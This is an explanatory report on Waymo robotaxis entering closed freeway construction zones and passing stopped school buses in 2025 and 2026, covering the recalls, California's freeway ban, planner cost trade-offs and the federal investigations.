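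But some harm never appears in a crash report. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance without hitting anything, any resulting injury to the patient won't appear in its crash record. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Other dangers are real but have not yet injured anyone. Thirteen Waymo cars drove into freeway closures in the incidents behind the June recall, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, which mentions no injuries. Even if each such entry had a one in ten chance of injuring a road worker, there would be about a one in four chance that all 13 caused no injuries.

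Crash rates also can't resolve an ethical objection. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes the argument that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by pointing out that people die of cancer anyway. Likewise, a road worker has not agreed to take part in a test, and benefits little if pedestrians elsewhere are safer. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. That finding supports keeping robotaxis on the streets where they are safer than people, but it doesn't require a regulator to allow them on a road where the company has not yet shown that they are.

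## Freeway construction zones: two recalls and a state ban

Waymo has the least evidence of safe driving on freeways. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes or ramps at least 24 times between April and November 2026, according to its two recalls, apparently without injuring anyone. Waymo told NHTSA in June that its software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given other hazards too much priority, or both. More recordings of roadworks would mainly help the software recognise them. Waymo may also have allowed its cars on freeways before they were ready.

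### Why a closed lane can look open

Because the stored map does not show the closure, the software treats the road as open until sensor data shows otherwise. The routing software may also list a closed ramp as open, in which case it will keep sending cars there until somebody corrects the error.

A self-driving car has to treat a row of cones as a continuous wall, even though it could physically drive through the gaps. The federal manual on road signs allows the spacing in feet between cones along a closed lane to be up to twice the speed limit in miles per hour. At 65 mph that is 130 feet, more than eight times the length of Waymo's Jaguar. Software that looks only for free space will find plenty of it behind the cones, where the crew has cleared the traffic.

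The barrier closing off a work zone varies from site to site. One crew may close a ramp with a sign on a folding stand, another with a line of barrels, a message board or a parked truck with flashing lights. Temporary lane lines may run across old ones that are still visible. Crews also move the cones as the work advances, so a layout that a car passed at 10 p.m. may have changed by midnight.

A car has less time to work all this out at freeway speed. The manual requires freeway cones to be at least 28 inches tall. From 500 feet away, a distance the car covers in about five seconds at 65 mph, a 28-inch cone looks about half as tall as the full moon. The car needs about 280 feet to stop if it brakes at half the force of gravity, hard enough to alarm passengers.

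But a crew that follows the manual also gives drivers much earlier notice. On a freeway, the first of three warning signs typically stands about a mile before the cones, a distance that takes 54 seconds to cover at 65 mph. A car that reads the sign and keeps it in memory has nearly a minute to change lanes and slow down, while one that waits to recognise the cones has a few seconds. The shortage of time is partly due to how the software uses signs the car has already passed.

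### What training on roadworks can improve

General driving datasets contain few work zones. In 2024, Anurag Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released the ROADWork dataset to test how well standard vision models perform in them. It contains images and videos of work zones in US cities, with labels for features such as cones, barriers, arrow boards, workers and signs.

Models that had not trained on the ROADWork dataset did badly, even open-vocabulary detectors, which search a picture for any object a user names. Training a detector on ROADWork raised its average precision by 32.2 points. Average precision is a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalizes false alarms. The trained models also found new roadworks in other image collections at 12.8 times the earlier rate, with fewer mistakes. A company has to search its own logs for work zones in much the same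 way.

Ghosh and colleagues then tested whether a model could predict where to drive. Given information about the objects in the work zone, it predicted the direction of the driver's next goal to within half a degree in 53.6 percent of cases, an improvement of 9.9 percentage points. Half a degree is a little over four feet at 500 feet, or about a third of a lane. For the whole path, the share within half a degree rose by 8.1 points to 75.3 percent.

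These results suggest that data can close the gap in recognition, but they are less encouraging about the decision that follows. The scores measure different things, so a 32-point gain in one can't be compared directly with a 10-point gain in another. Still, a model that could identify the equipment missed the half-degree mark for almost half of its goals. The experiments used recorded video and research models, and Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, so the results indicate how hard the task is more than how well Waymo's software performs.

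A car can also receive data about a closure before its sensors detect it. The US Department of Transportation has developed a common format for this data, the Work Zone Data Exchange. Road agencies can use it to publish where a closure starts and ends, which lanes it affects, when the crew expects to work and whether workers are present. A robotaxi company could mark those lanes as closed on its map and route every car around them.

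Such feeds often describe planned work, which may differ from what is happening on the road. Crews start late, finish early or move to another lane, emergency repairs may never appear, and not every agency publishes a feed. If the feed lists a closure that has already ended, a robotaxi makes a needless detour. If it omits a closure, the car is no worse off than it would have been without a feed, unless the software assumes that a lane is open because no closure is listed.

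### Cones, concrete and a pit

Robotaxis had trouble with roadworks before they started driving on freeways. In May 2021 a Waymo minivan in Chandler, Arizona, stopped when it came to traffic cones at a turn. A remote worker gave it wrong guidance, and it drove off more than once before Waymo's roadside staff could take over. In August 2023 a car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, drove into wet concrete in San Francisco and got stuck, although the city said cones and workers with flags marked the site. In August 2025 one of Baidu's Apollo Go cars fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger aboard, who was not seriously injured.

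The car in Chandler evidently detected the cones but could not determine how to respond to them. The other two cars appear to have misidentified something else as a road. Both kinds of failure were public knowledge before Waymo took paying passengers onto freeways, but these cars had been moving slowly, and the one in Chandler could stop while people resolved the problem.

Waymo said it had studied construction, along with hazards such as hydroplaning and drivers who cut in, as it prepared for higher speeds, according to SA Observer's *Waymo Launches Freeway Robotaxi Rides For First Time*. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reports that the company had run freeway rides for employees and their guests for more than a year. Co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called driverless freeway travel "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master." Waymo based its decision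 to launch on millions of freeway miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, as well as on other testing, according to its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025).

That is a lot of preparation by the standard of the rules. California's current regulations require 50,000 miles of testing in each phase before a company can move a passenger car to the next, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The agency's summary lists no separate minimum for freeways. A mileage total cannot show how many of the miles ran past night-time closures, or how many ramps were closed on the routes employees happened to choose.

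### Six entries in Phoenix

The first case Waymo disclosed of a car entering a closed lane was in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, five months after the public launch. Five more followed there on April 19. Waymo told NHTSA that in all six cases the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones.

Waymo had been running cars without a safety driver on Phoenix freeways since 2024, longer than anywhere else, so unfamiliar territory is a poor explanation. The closures were also scheduled, and Waymo's routing software could have avoided all of those ramps if the company had obtained the schedule and acted on it. Five entries on one day suggest that the cars repeated an error at one site or a few similar ones, though Waymo did not give the locations.

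Waymo's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews incidents, began meeting about these events on April 20. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had put "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures and response to them. This restriction was the first correction, two months before the one Waymo filed as a recall remedy. Journalists usually leave it out and count the pause in May as the first.

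None of this appeared in the public crash data, since the cars had hit nothing. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that when Waymo announced the June recall, federal records listed only four incidents involving its cars on or near Phoenix-area freeways, and none concerned a construction zone.

### Seven entries in the Bay Area

On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where crews were at work. Unlike the cars in Phoenix, these were already on the freeway and moved into a closed lane beside them by driving between the cones. Waymo attributed the entries to its software's priorities, its recognition of roadworks, or both.

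Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo with his fiancée that May when it drove through a work zone with police behind it. He told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car "sped up." It eventually left the freeway and pulled off in a residential neighbourhood. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) quotes a post in which Slade wrote that the car had driven through cones and swerved around large trucks.

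Slade could not know what the software had detected, and a frightened passenger cannot judge speed precisely. But his account matches Waymo's description of the defect, in which cars could enter construction zones and "drive at speed" in them. His account also helps distinguish entering a zone from continuing through it at speed, two mistakes that a count of entries combines. A car may have a reason to cross a line of cones briefly, for instance to avoid a truck that swerves towards it, but it has no good reason to continue past a road crew at freeway speed.

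Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19 until the company could identify the root causes. The committee cited the seven entries "and other events" that it did not describe, so the June filing's count of 13 entries is a minimum.

When Waymo confirmed the pause, it said that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. The remark was presumably meant to reassure, and it does show that the cars usually handle these zones, but it also makes a general shortage of data hard to believe. The figure covers every type of road, and most of the zones were probably on city streets, where traffic is slower and layouts are different. But even if only one pass in a hundred was on a freeway, the fleet would have made about 18,000 passes through freeway work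 zones in the six months after the public launch.

### Seen, or seen and outweighed

The two causes that Waymo named are easy to tell apart in principle and hard to separate in a planner's arithmetic. A planner typically gives each possible path a cost and picks the cheapest. Suppose that driving into a closed lane costs 100 points and hitting a vehicle costs 1,000. A truck ahead is braking, and the software puts the chance of hitting it at 2 percent if the car stays in its lane, for an expected cost of 20. The alternative is to move through the cones, and the cost of that depends on how sure the software is that the lane is closed:

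cost of moving over = probability that the lane is closed × cost of entering a closed lane

Suppose the penalty for entering a closed lane is 100 points, multiplied by the probability the software assigns to the lane being closed. If the software is 90 percent sure, the penalty is 90 points and the car stays where it is. If it is only 10 percent sure, the penalty is 10 points and the car drives through the cones because the software failed to recognize the closure. If the engineers had set the full penalty at 15 points, the car would move over even if the software were certain that the lane was closed, which is a failure of priorities.

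Either fault can hide the other. If engineers respond to the first failure by raising the penalty for entering a closed lane from 100 to 300, a car that is 10 percent sure a lane is closed calculates a penalty of 30 and stays out. Cars stop entering closed lanes, although the software recognises cones no better than before. Later, a car meets a more confusing layout and is only 5 percent sure, so it calculates a penalty of 15 and drives into the closed lane. A fix like this could work for weeks or months and then appear to fail, even though nobody had changed the software.

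Engineers can't solve the problem by penalizing closed lanes so heavily that the car never enters them, because sometimes the closed lane is the right choice. If the chance of hitting the truck is 50 percent and nobody is working behind the cones, a good human driver would swerve. The software has to estimate how dangerous each choice is, including whether there are people on foot in the closed lane.

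Waymo can separate the two causes because it has the recordings and a simulator. Engineers can replay the event with the closed lane correctly labelled. If the planner still chooses that lane, its priorities are wrong. Otherwise, the software originally failed to recognize the closure. Waymo's filing mentions an effort to identify root causes, yet the version it submitted on July 2, after it had designed and installed a remedy, still uses "and/or" to describe the defect. The seven cars may have failed in more than one way, or Waymo may have seen no advantage in being more specific.

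### What the June update changed

Waymo first reported the recall to NHTSA on June 12, four days after its Safety Board decided on it, according to NHTSA's (2026) acknowledgement. In the version of the report dated June 17, Waymo only outlined the remedy, promising that its cars would be better at avoiding construction zones and at detecting when they were inside one. The July version gives more detail.

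According to that version, the new software recognised freeway construction zones better and prioritised them more appropriately over other hazards, addressing the two causes Waymo had named. It also slowed the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and improved its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures and keep cars out of them, which was needed after the Phoenix events. It also gave remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

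Several of these measures take effect only after a car has mistakenly entered a construction zone. Waymo evidently expected that some cars would still get in, and wanted those cars to slow down and get help. This is sensible engineering, since a car passing a crew at 15 mph is much less dangerous than one going 65.

Waymo had updated all 3,871 cars by June 29. It told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on June 25, but news reports date the return more than a month later. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported it on July 29. Waymo's spokesperson said at the end of July that the company was "welcoming riders on freeways again", starting in Phoenix, with San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Miami to follow. Waymo probably returned its cars to freeways without public passengers in late June and tested the update there for about five weeks before it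 let customers on.

If so, Waymo did not release the update to customers straight from the simulator, but five weeks is a short time if failures depend on unusual arrangements of cones. To learn much about closures in that time, Waymo would have had to send its cars towards them deliberately, but its new operational measures were designed to keep cars away from planned closures.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

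Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to the recall documents that Rivers described. The count begins about nine weeks after riders returned to the Phoenix freeways. Waymo may have had no such incidents in August and September, or its review may have started on October 1. Waymo does not publish how many freeway miles its cars drive, so readers cannot tell whether eight incidents in 37 days was a better or worse rate than in the spring.

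On November 6 the company limited where its cars could drive so that they would meet fewer closures, as Infobae reported. Three more cars entered closed lanes on November 9. The year's record was by then as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Entries disclosed | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving, then improved the cars' awareness of closures |
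| May 18 | 7, in the Bay Area | Paused freeway service, then updated the software in June |
| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Limited driving where closures were likely |
| November 9 | 3 | Suspended freeway service and recalled the fleet again |

Waymo had made three corrections, and cars entered closed lanes after each one. The limits set on November 6 failed after three days. Such limits work only if the company knows where the closures are. One explanation is that Waymo's information omitted the November 9 closure or was out of date. In that case, the cars again had to rely on recognising the cones, the ability that was in doubt.

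Accounts of the autumn entries in California do not fully agree. The DMV cited three Waymo cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. CBS News and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* also describe three cars entering one closure, but The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the cars entered restricted zones on separate occasions. The CBS and KQED version is better supported because both outlets worked from the DMV's statement. Both versions could be true if the cars reached the same closure at different times.

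The sources' disagreement over the date of the Burlingame incident is more serious. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives November 5, citing DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman. That would place the Burlingame cars among the eight, with three others on November 9. KQED, writing on November 17, placed the incident in the previous week, which fits November 9. Waymo's total is 11 on either date, but if KQED is right, the cars that alarmed the DMV were the ones that had got past Waymo's new limits.

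The 24 entries may have happened at far fewer than 24 closures, which matters for the argument about data. Three cars that misread one set of cones give engineers three recordings of nearly the same scene. They aren't three independent lessons, and they don't show that the software fails in many different places. The same applies to the seven cars on May 18 and the five on April 19. When thousands of cars run the same software, a few badly handled layouts can produce a long list of incidents.

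Waymo filed its second freeway recall, number 26E086, on November 19. It covers all 4,488 of the company's cars, which use either the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system. The June recall covered only the fifth. Waymo blamed "unusual circumstances" without explaining what made them unusual, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

### The highway patrol's traffic break

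The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where California Highway Patrol officers were using a traffic break to hold back cars and clear debris from the road. A driverless Waymo car passed the slowed traffic and tried to get around the patrol cars.

Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block the robotaxi with their cars before it stayed back with the other traffic. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. A video drew more than 3.3 million views. The highway patrol said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident. Groveman dated the incident November 6, one day after the date he gave for the Burlingame entries.

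Hogan's experience showed that a driver who has never heard of a traffic break can still respond safely by staying behind the police. The Waymo car instead seems to have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake. If so, it recognised the objects but misclassified what they were doing, like the software in Koopman's example, which confuses a stop sign held by a road worker with one fixed in the ground.

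The June update may not have helped even if it worked as Waymo intended. Waymo said the update improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Officers clearing debris from an ordinary stretch of freeway might not meet that condition. Waymo had tied the improvement to the setting where the fault was found, although drivers have to obey a patrol car's signals on any road.

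### California's order

The DMV issued its order on November 11, and it became public on November 17. The order relies on rules the agency adopted on April 28, which let it impose targeted limits on a company's fleet when public safety requires them, including limits on the fleet's size and on where, how fast and in what weather it operates. In 2023, the agency took the broader step of suspending Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. With Waymo, it could ban freeway driving and leave the city service running.

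The April rules also let police issue a notice of noncompliance to a company whose car commits a moving violation. Before, an officer who stopped a driverless car had no driver to ticket. Companies must also report hard braking, system failures and immobilised cars. The DMV's summary does not list entries into closed lanes among the new data, so an entry without a crash could still be missing from the statistics unless the police or the company reports it.

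The order changed both of Waymo's permits for driverless cars, one for testing and one for commercial service. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo could neither operate nor test on the state's freeways. That holds for driverless cars, but the company told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, those tests might take place outside California.

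Groveman based the order on "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where workers and equipment were present. He stressed that the incursions had continued after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The DMV has not published a standard for lifting the ban, so Waymo has to persuade officials who have already seen one set of corrections prove inadequate.

The order applied only to California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company's freeway markets by then also included Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Cars in every city run the same driving software, so to defend keeping the Phoenix service, Waymo would have had to show that the closures there were easier to handle, which would have been difficult after the events of April.

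Defenders of Waymo can fairly object that no one was hurt in the incidents behind the order, and that no one knows whether Waymo's cars enter closed lanes more often than human drivers do. About 900 people die in crashes in American work zones each year, most of them drivers and passengers. Longer trips on city streets also have drawbacks, and Engadget noted that losing the freeways could change the length and price of rides.

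The DMV's case does not depend on Waymo being worse than the average driver, though, because cars that share a software fault can keep entering closures until the company intervenes. Cones can't physically stop a car, so the workers behind them rely almost entirely on drivers to stay out.

### Missing data, wrong priorities or too much haste

The Phoenix entries are the clearest case of missing information, because the cars lacked a current list of closed ramps. Driving millions more miles would have been an inefficient way to learn about closures that a road agency had already scheduled. More examples of ramp closure signs should help a car that meets an unlisted closure, and the ROADWork results suggest that the gain could be large. For scheduled closures, though, the easiest protection is to give the car the list in advance.

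The planner's priorities were probably at least part of the cause in the Bay Area. Waymo named them, changed them in the remedy and described cars that left an open lane and drove through the cones to avoid something else. A car that had only failed to detect the roadworks would more likely have stayed in its lane. This evidence isn't conclusive because, by the arithmetic above, a planner with sound priorities would do the same if it were uncertain that the lane was closed. More recordings would help reduce that uncertainty, but engineers would still have to decide how much risk the planner should accept to stay out of a closed lane.

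The autumn entries are harder to classify because Waymo has disclosed so little about them. It would help to know whether the cars that entered closed lanes in October slowed down, since the June software was supposed to slow a car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. If they slowed down, the software had detected the construction zone, and the fault lay in the decision to enter or to stay. If they kept going at freeway speed, detection had failed again, despite an update meant to improve it and thousands of work zones to learn from. Waymo's recordings would show which happened.

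The November 2025 launch is easier to defend against a charge of haste than what came later. Waymo had driven millions of freeway miles and thought about construction zones before the launch, and nothing public suggests that it knew of the fault. A stricter company would have staged dozens of freeway closures on a test track and tested its cars on them at full speed before carrying passengers.

By October Waymo knew much more, having recalled its cars for entering closed lanes, installed a remedy and told the regulator it had done so. The first new entry could have been a case that the update missed, but Waymo kept carrying passengers on freeways while the number rose to eight. On November 6 it responded by steering the cars away from closures, though it could have taken them off freeways as it had in May. It suspended freeway service nationwide only after three more entries and an order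 from California.

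## Stopped school buses: a fault that came with an update

Waymo has not said which of the two causes it suspects sent its cars into closed freeway lanes, but it has explained its school-bus fault much more exactly. A 2025 software update made the cars misjudge what a stopped bus was about to do, and the planner then prioritized getting out of the bus's way over waiting for it. The fault is therefore a good test of whether such failures come from too little data or from the goals engineers give the software.

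All 50 states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. The stop arm is a hinged stop sign that swings out from the driver's side of the bus. Texas law requires a complete stop, so slowing down to look is not enough, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Oncoming traffic must also stop, because children may cross the road in front of the bus. Texas makes a limited exception for highways with a physical divider, according to the law firm Reyes Law.

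### Why the car moved off

Waymo's recall filing to NHTSA, number 25E084, describes how its cars can drive on while a school bus's stop arm is still out. The car correctly stops, or starts to stop, as it approaches a bus with its signals on. While it waits, the software keeps predicting what nearby road users intend to do, and sometimes determines that the car may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The planner is designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include city buses, so the car drives on.

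The goal suits a city bus trying to pull away from the kerb, but a school bus driver has stopped on purpose and needs other traffic to stay stopped.

Waymo's cars had this goal long before they had the fault. According to the filing, the behaviour appeared only with the software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed the method for predicting what other road users intend, but the failure appeared in a different part of the software. Engineers call a fault a regression when an update breaks something that used to work.

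A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 50 points to blocking a bus whose driver wants to move and 20 points to passing a bus with its signals on. If the old software puts the chance that the driver wants to move at 10 percent, waiting has an expected penalty of 5 points, so the car waits. If the new software puts the chance at 60 percent, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 30 points, so the car passes the bus. The update didn't change the penalties; the one for passing a school bus was always far too low, but the car still waited under the old predictions.

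Waymo's fix is consistent with this explanation. When a school bus has its signals on, the new software no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying put. In the example, this is like raising the penalty for passing the bus from 20 points to 100, so that the car waits even if the predicted chance that the bus driver wants to leave is 100%. Waymo did not say whether it also changed the predictions.

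Waymo's cars got worse around stopped school buses while the fleet was gaining experience every week. By the rough estimate of one stopped bus every 1,800 miles, they had already met tens of thousands of them. The predictions may have been the part that got worse, and more recordings of stopped buses might have improved them, but that does not explain why the decline happened when it did.

### What old miles say about new software

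Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That was about a month before the faulty release, so the cars had driven those miles with earlier software. Koopman argued in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, the earlier miles "clearly did not predict safety around school buses accurately."

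More miles lead to fewer faults only if each release keeps the abilities of the one before. Most of the software carries over between releases, so a long driving record is still some evidence about the latest version. But it is much weaker evidence about the behaviours that an update alters, and a company may not know in advance which those are.

Engineers try to ensure this with regression tests, in which they run the new release through situations that the old one handled well. Waymo's recordings of past school-bus stops would have suited such tests. A stopped bus behaves much the same whatever the robotaxi does, so a replay is fairly realistic. If engineers had replayed 5,000 of these stops and the fault affected only one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would have been exp(−5), or about 0.7 percent. Waymo did not explain in the filing why its checks before release missed the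 fault.

Data could therefore have helped prevent this failure, but more for testing the new software than for training it further. Waymo very probably already had enough recordings for such tests.

### Eight weeks from the first event to the repair

The first event Waymo traced to the fault happened on September 22, 2025, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded in. Waymo's own monitoring detected the event, and nobody issued a citation.

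On the same day in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then turned right to clear the bus's front corner and left to cross in front of it. It passed the crossing arm, a bar that swings out ahead of the bus, and came close to children who were getting off. It then turned left again and drove along the whole left side of the bus, past the stop arm. A news report about this case led NHTSA to open an investigation, PE25013, on October 17. The Atlanta case may well be separate from Waymo's first event, because the Atlanta car stopped and the car in the first event only slowed.

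In October, Waymo noticed that its cars were passing school buses with their stop arms out more often than before. Its engineers found the cause and wrote a correction. On October 30, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The hotfix reached the cars in stages between November 5 and 17.

On November 24, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had a suitable fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board met on December 2 and decided on a recall after considering, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed the recall, which covered 3,067 cars, on December 10.

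The repair took 56 days from the first known event, which is quick by carmakers' standards but a long time for a school to wait. Waymo's cars kept encountering school buses throughout, including during the week or so between the committee's decision that the fault needed an urgent fix and the first cars receiving one.

### Why the counts differ

| Who counted | Period in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|---|
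| Waymo: citations it linked to the fault | September 25 to November 14 | 12 |
| Austin's school district: violations on video | August 19 to November 14 | 19 |
| Atlanta's school district: violations | May to November 11 | 6 |

Part of the difference comes from the dates. Austin's count starts on August 19, the first day of school, according to FOX 7 Austin's *VIDEO: Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. That was a day before the faulty release and weeks before most cars had it. Atlanta's count starts earlier, in May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

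The rest probably comes from what Waymo counts as the fault. Its filing covers cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off too early. NewsNation reports that some of the Austin videos show Waymos that did not stop for the bus at all. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin district's transport, said the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not even stop before reaching it, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In Atlanta, Waymos crossed a double yellow line at least three times to get around a bus.

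By mid-November the two districts had recorded 25 violations. By Waymo's count, the update could have caused at most 12 of them, and at least 13 others have no published explanation. So the update made an existing problem worse. Waymo also described its engineers as looking into "increased rates" of such events, which implies that the earlier rate was above zero. NHTSA judged in October that similar incidents had probably happened before.

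Koopman argued that if the cars had been passing stopped school buses all along, Waymo either did not know or did not act until other people complained, and that if the behaviour was new, the company's testing had missed it. The dates suggest that both are partly true.

Austin's count is also high because the district looks for violations with cameras on all 519 of its buses. The cameras automatically send footage to a contractor, whose staff screen it before the district's police decide whether to mail the car's owner a citation. Koopman thought the Atlanta reports depended more on somebody seeing a robotaxi commit a violation. A city without cameras may have as many violations as Austin without recording any.

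### Austin's request and a four-hour session with seven buses

Waymo told the Austin district on November 5 that it had updated the software. On November 20 the district's lawyers wrote that Waymo's cars had committed five more violations since then. They put the average at 1.5 a week, according to Quartz's *waymo has a school bus problem*. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

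The five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district supposed. All five were counted by November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing the update, so some or all of the cars may still have been running the old software. But on December 1, when every car should have had the update, a Waymo passed an Austin bus that was loading students. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

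Waymo refused to suspend its service. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and "respectfully declined to stop operating" (Wilkins, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). Atlanta's schools made a similar request (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

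The district was asking for a lot, since eight hours of every school day, including both rush hours, is a large part of a taxi company's business. No car had hit anyone at a bus stop, and Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, maintained that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). But there were cheaper options than a full stop. Koopman suggested putting safety drivers in the cars or using parents' bus-tracking apps to route the cars away from buses, but as far as he knew, Waymo did neither.

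Waymo did accept an offer to collect data. In early December the district lent it a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. The company brought two cars, and for four hours district staff did whatever Waymo's team asked. Waymo later described the session as a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions," according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin despite company saying*.

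The focus on light patterns suggests that Waymo suspected a second problem. The August fault was in the software's predictions and priorities, and a car could have it even while reading the bus's lights perfectly. Light patterns matter only if the software has trouble telling whether the signals are on. More examples can help with that kind of recognition problem, and Waymo did not need to drive millions of miles to get them.

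Three more violations followed in December and another on January 12, 2026, bringing the district's total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. On December 19, a car slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. By then, Austin's cameras had filmed at least 22 cases, seven of them with children visible.

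### A wrong answer from Michigan

Federal investigators have described only one of the Austin violations in detail, the one on January 12. Their preliminary account is in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), part of case HWY26FH007.

At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turn lane and no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

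An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

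This failure differed from the one in the recall. The car stopped and stayed stopped, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it was trying to clear the way for the bus. Its software could not determine whether the bus's signals were on, despite good light and a clear view, and sent the question to a person, who gave the wrong answer. Better recognition would have made the question unnecessary, so more recordings of bus lights might have prevented this failure.

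The NTSB has not said what the assistant could see, why the answer was wrong, or why one wrong answer was enough for the car to pass the bus, though a car that requests help because its software is uncertain has little basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo could program its cars to wait in such cases until the stop arms fold in, whatever the assistant says. A car would then occasionally get stuck facing a parked bus that has no signals on, which is presumably why Waymo lets a person decide.

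Mistakes of this kind by remote assistants become regular as a fleet grows. Peña said in January that Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in*. If there were 3,000 encounters a week, the cars requested help with one in 20, and assistants got 1 percent of the answers wrong, there would be 150 requests and one or two wrong answers a week. A fleet a hundredth of the size, with equally good software and equally careful staff, would get one wrong answer in about 15 months, and its operator might never learn of the problem.

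Two days later another Waymo passed an Austin bus, this time on a route for students with special needs. The NTSB announced its investigation on January 23. On March 25 a Waymo passed a bus that was loading children, and the agency added that case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of these incidents. CBS News reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so the final report may come early in 2027.

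### The recall query

NHTSA closed its first investigation on November 6, 2026, and replaced it with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 cars. The agency will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as writing that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date.

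That majority is hard to interpret because the agency is keeping the total confidential. The public version lists only eight citations from Austin, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Most of the publicly known violations came before Waymo finished the update. The two districts recorded 25 before then and about ten afterwards, with seven in Austin and the rest in Atlanta, where the count rose from six to nine by late January. If NHTSA's tally includes the 25 early cases, it must also include at least 26 later ones, most of which nobody has described publicly.

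Many of those may be incidents that only Waymo's own cars recorded. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to the company dated December 3, uses a broader definition of the behaviour than a traffic ticket would, including, for example, passing a bus that is only beginning to extend its stop arm. NHTSA asked for field reports and complaints as well as citations.

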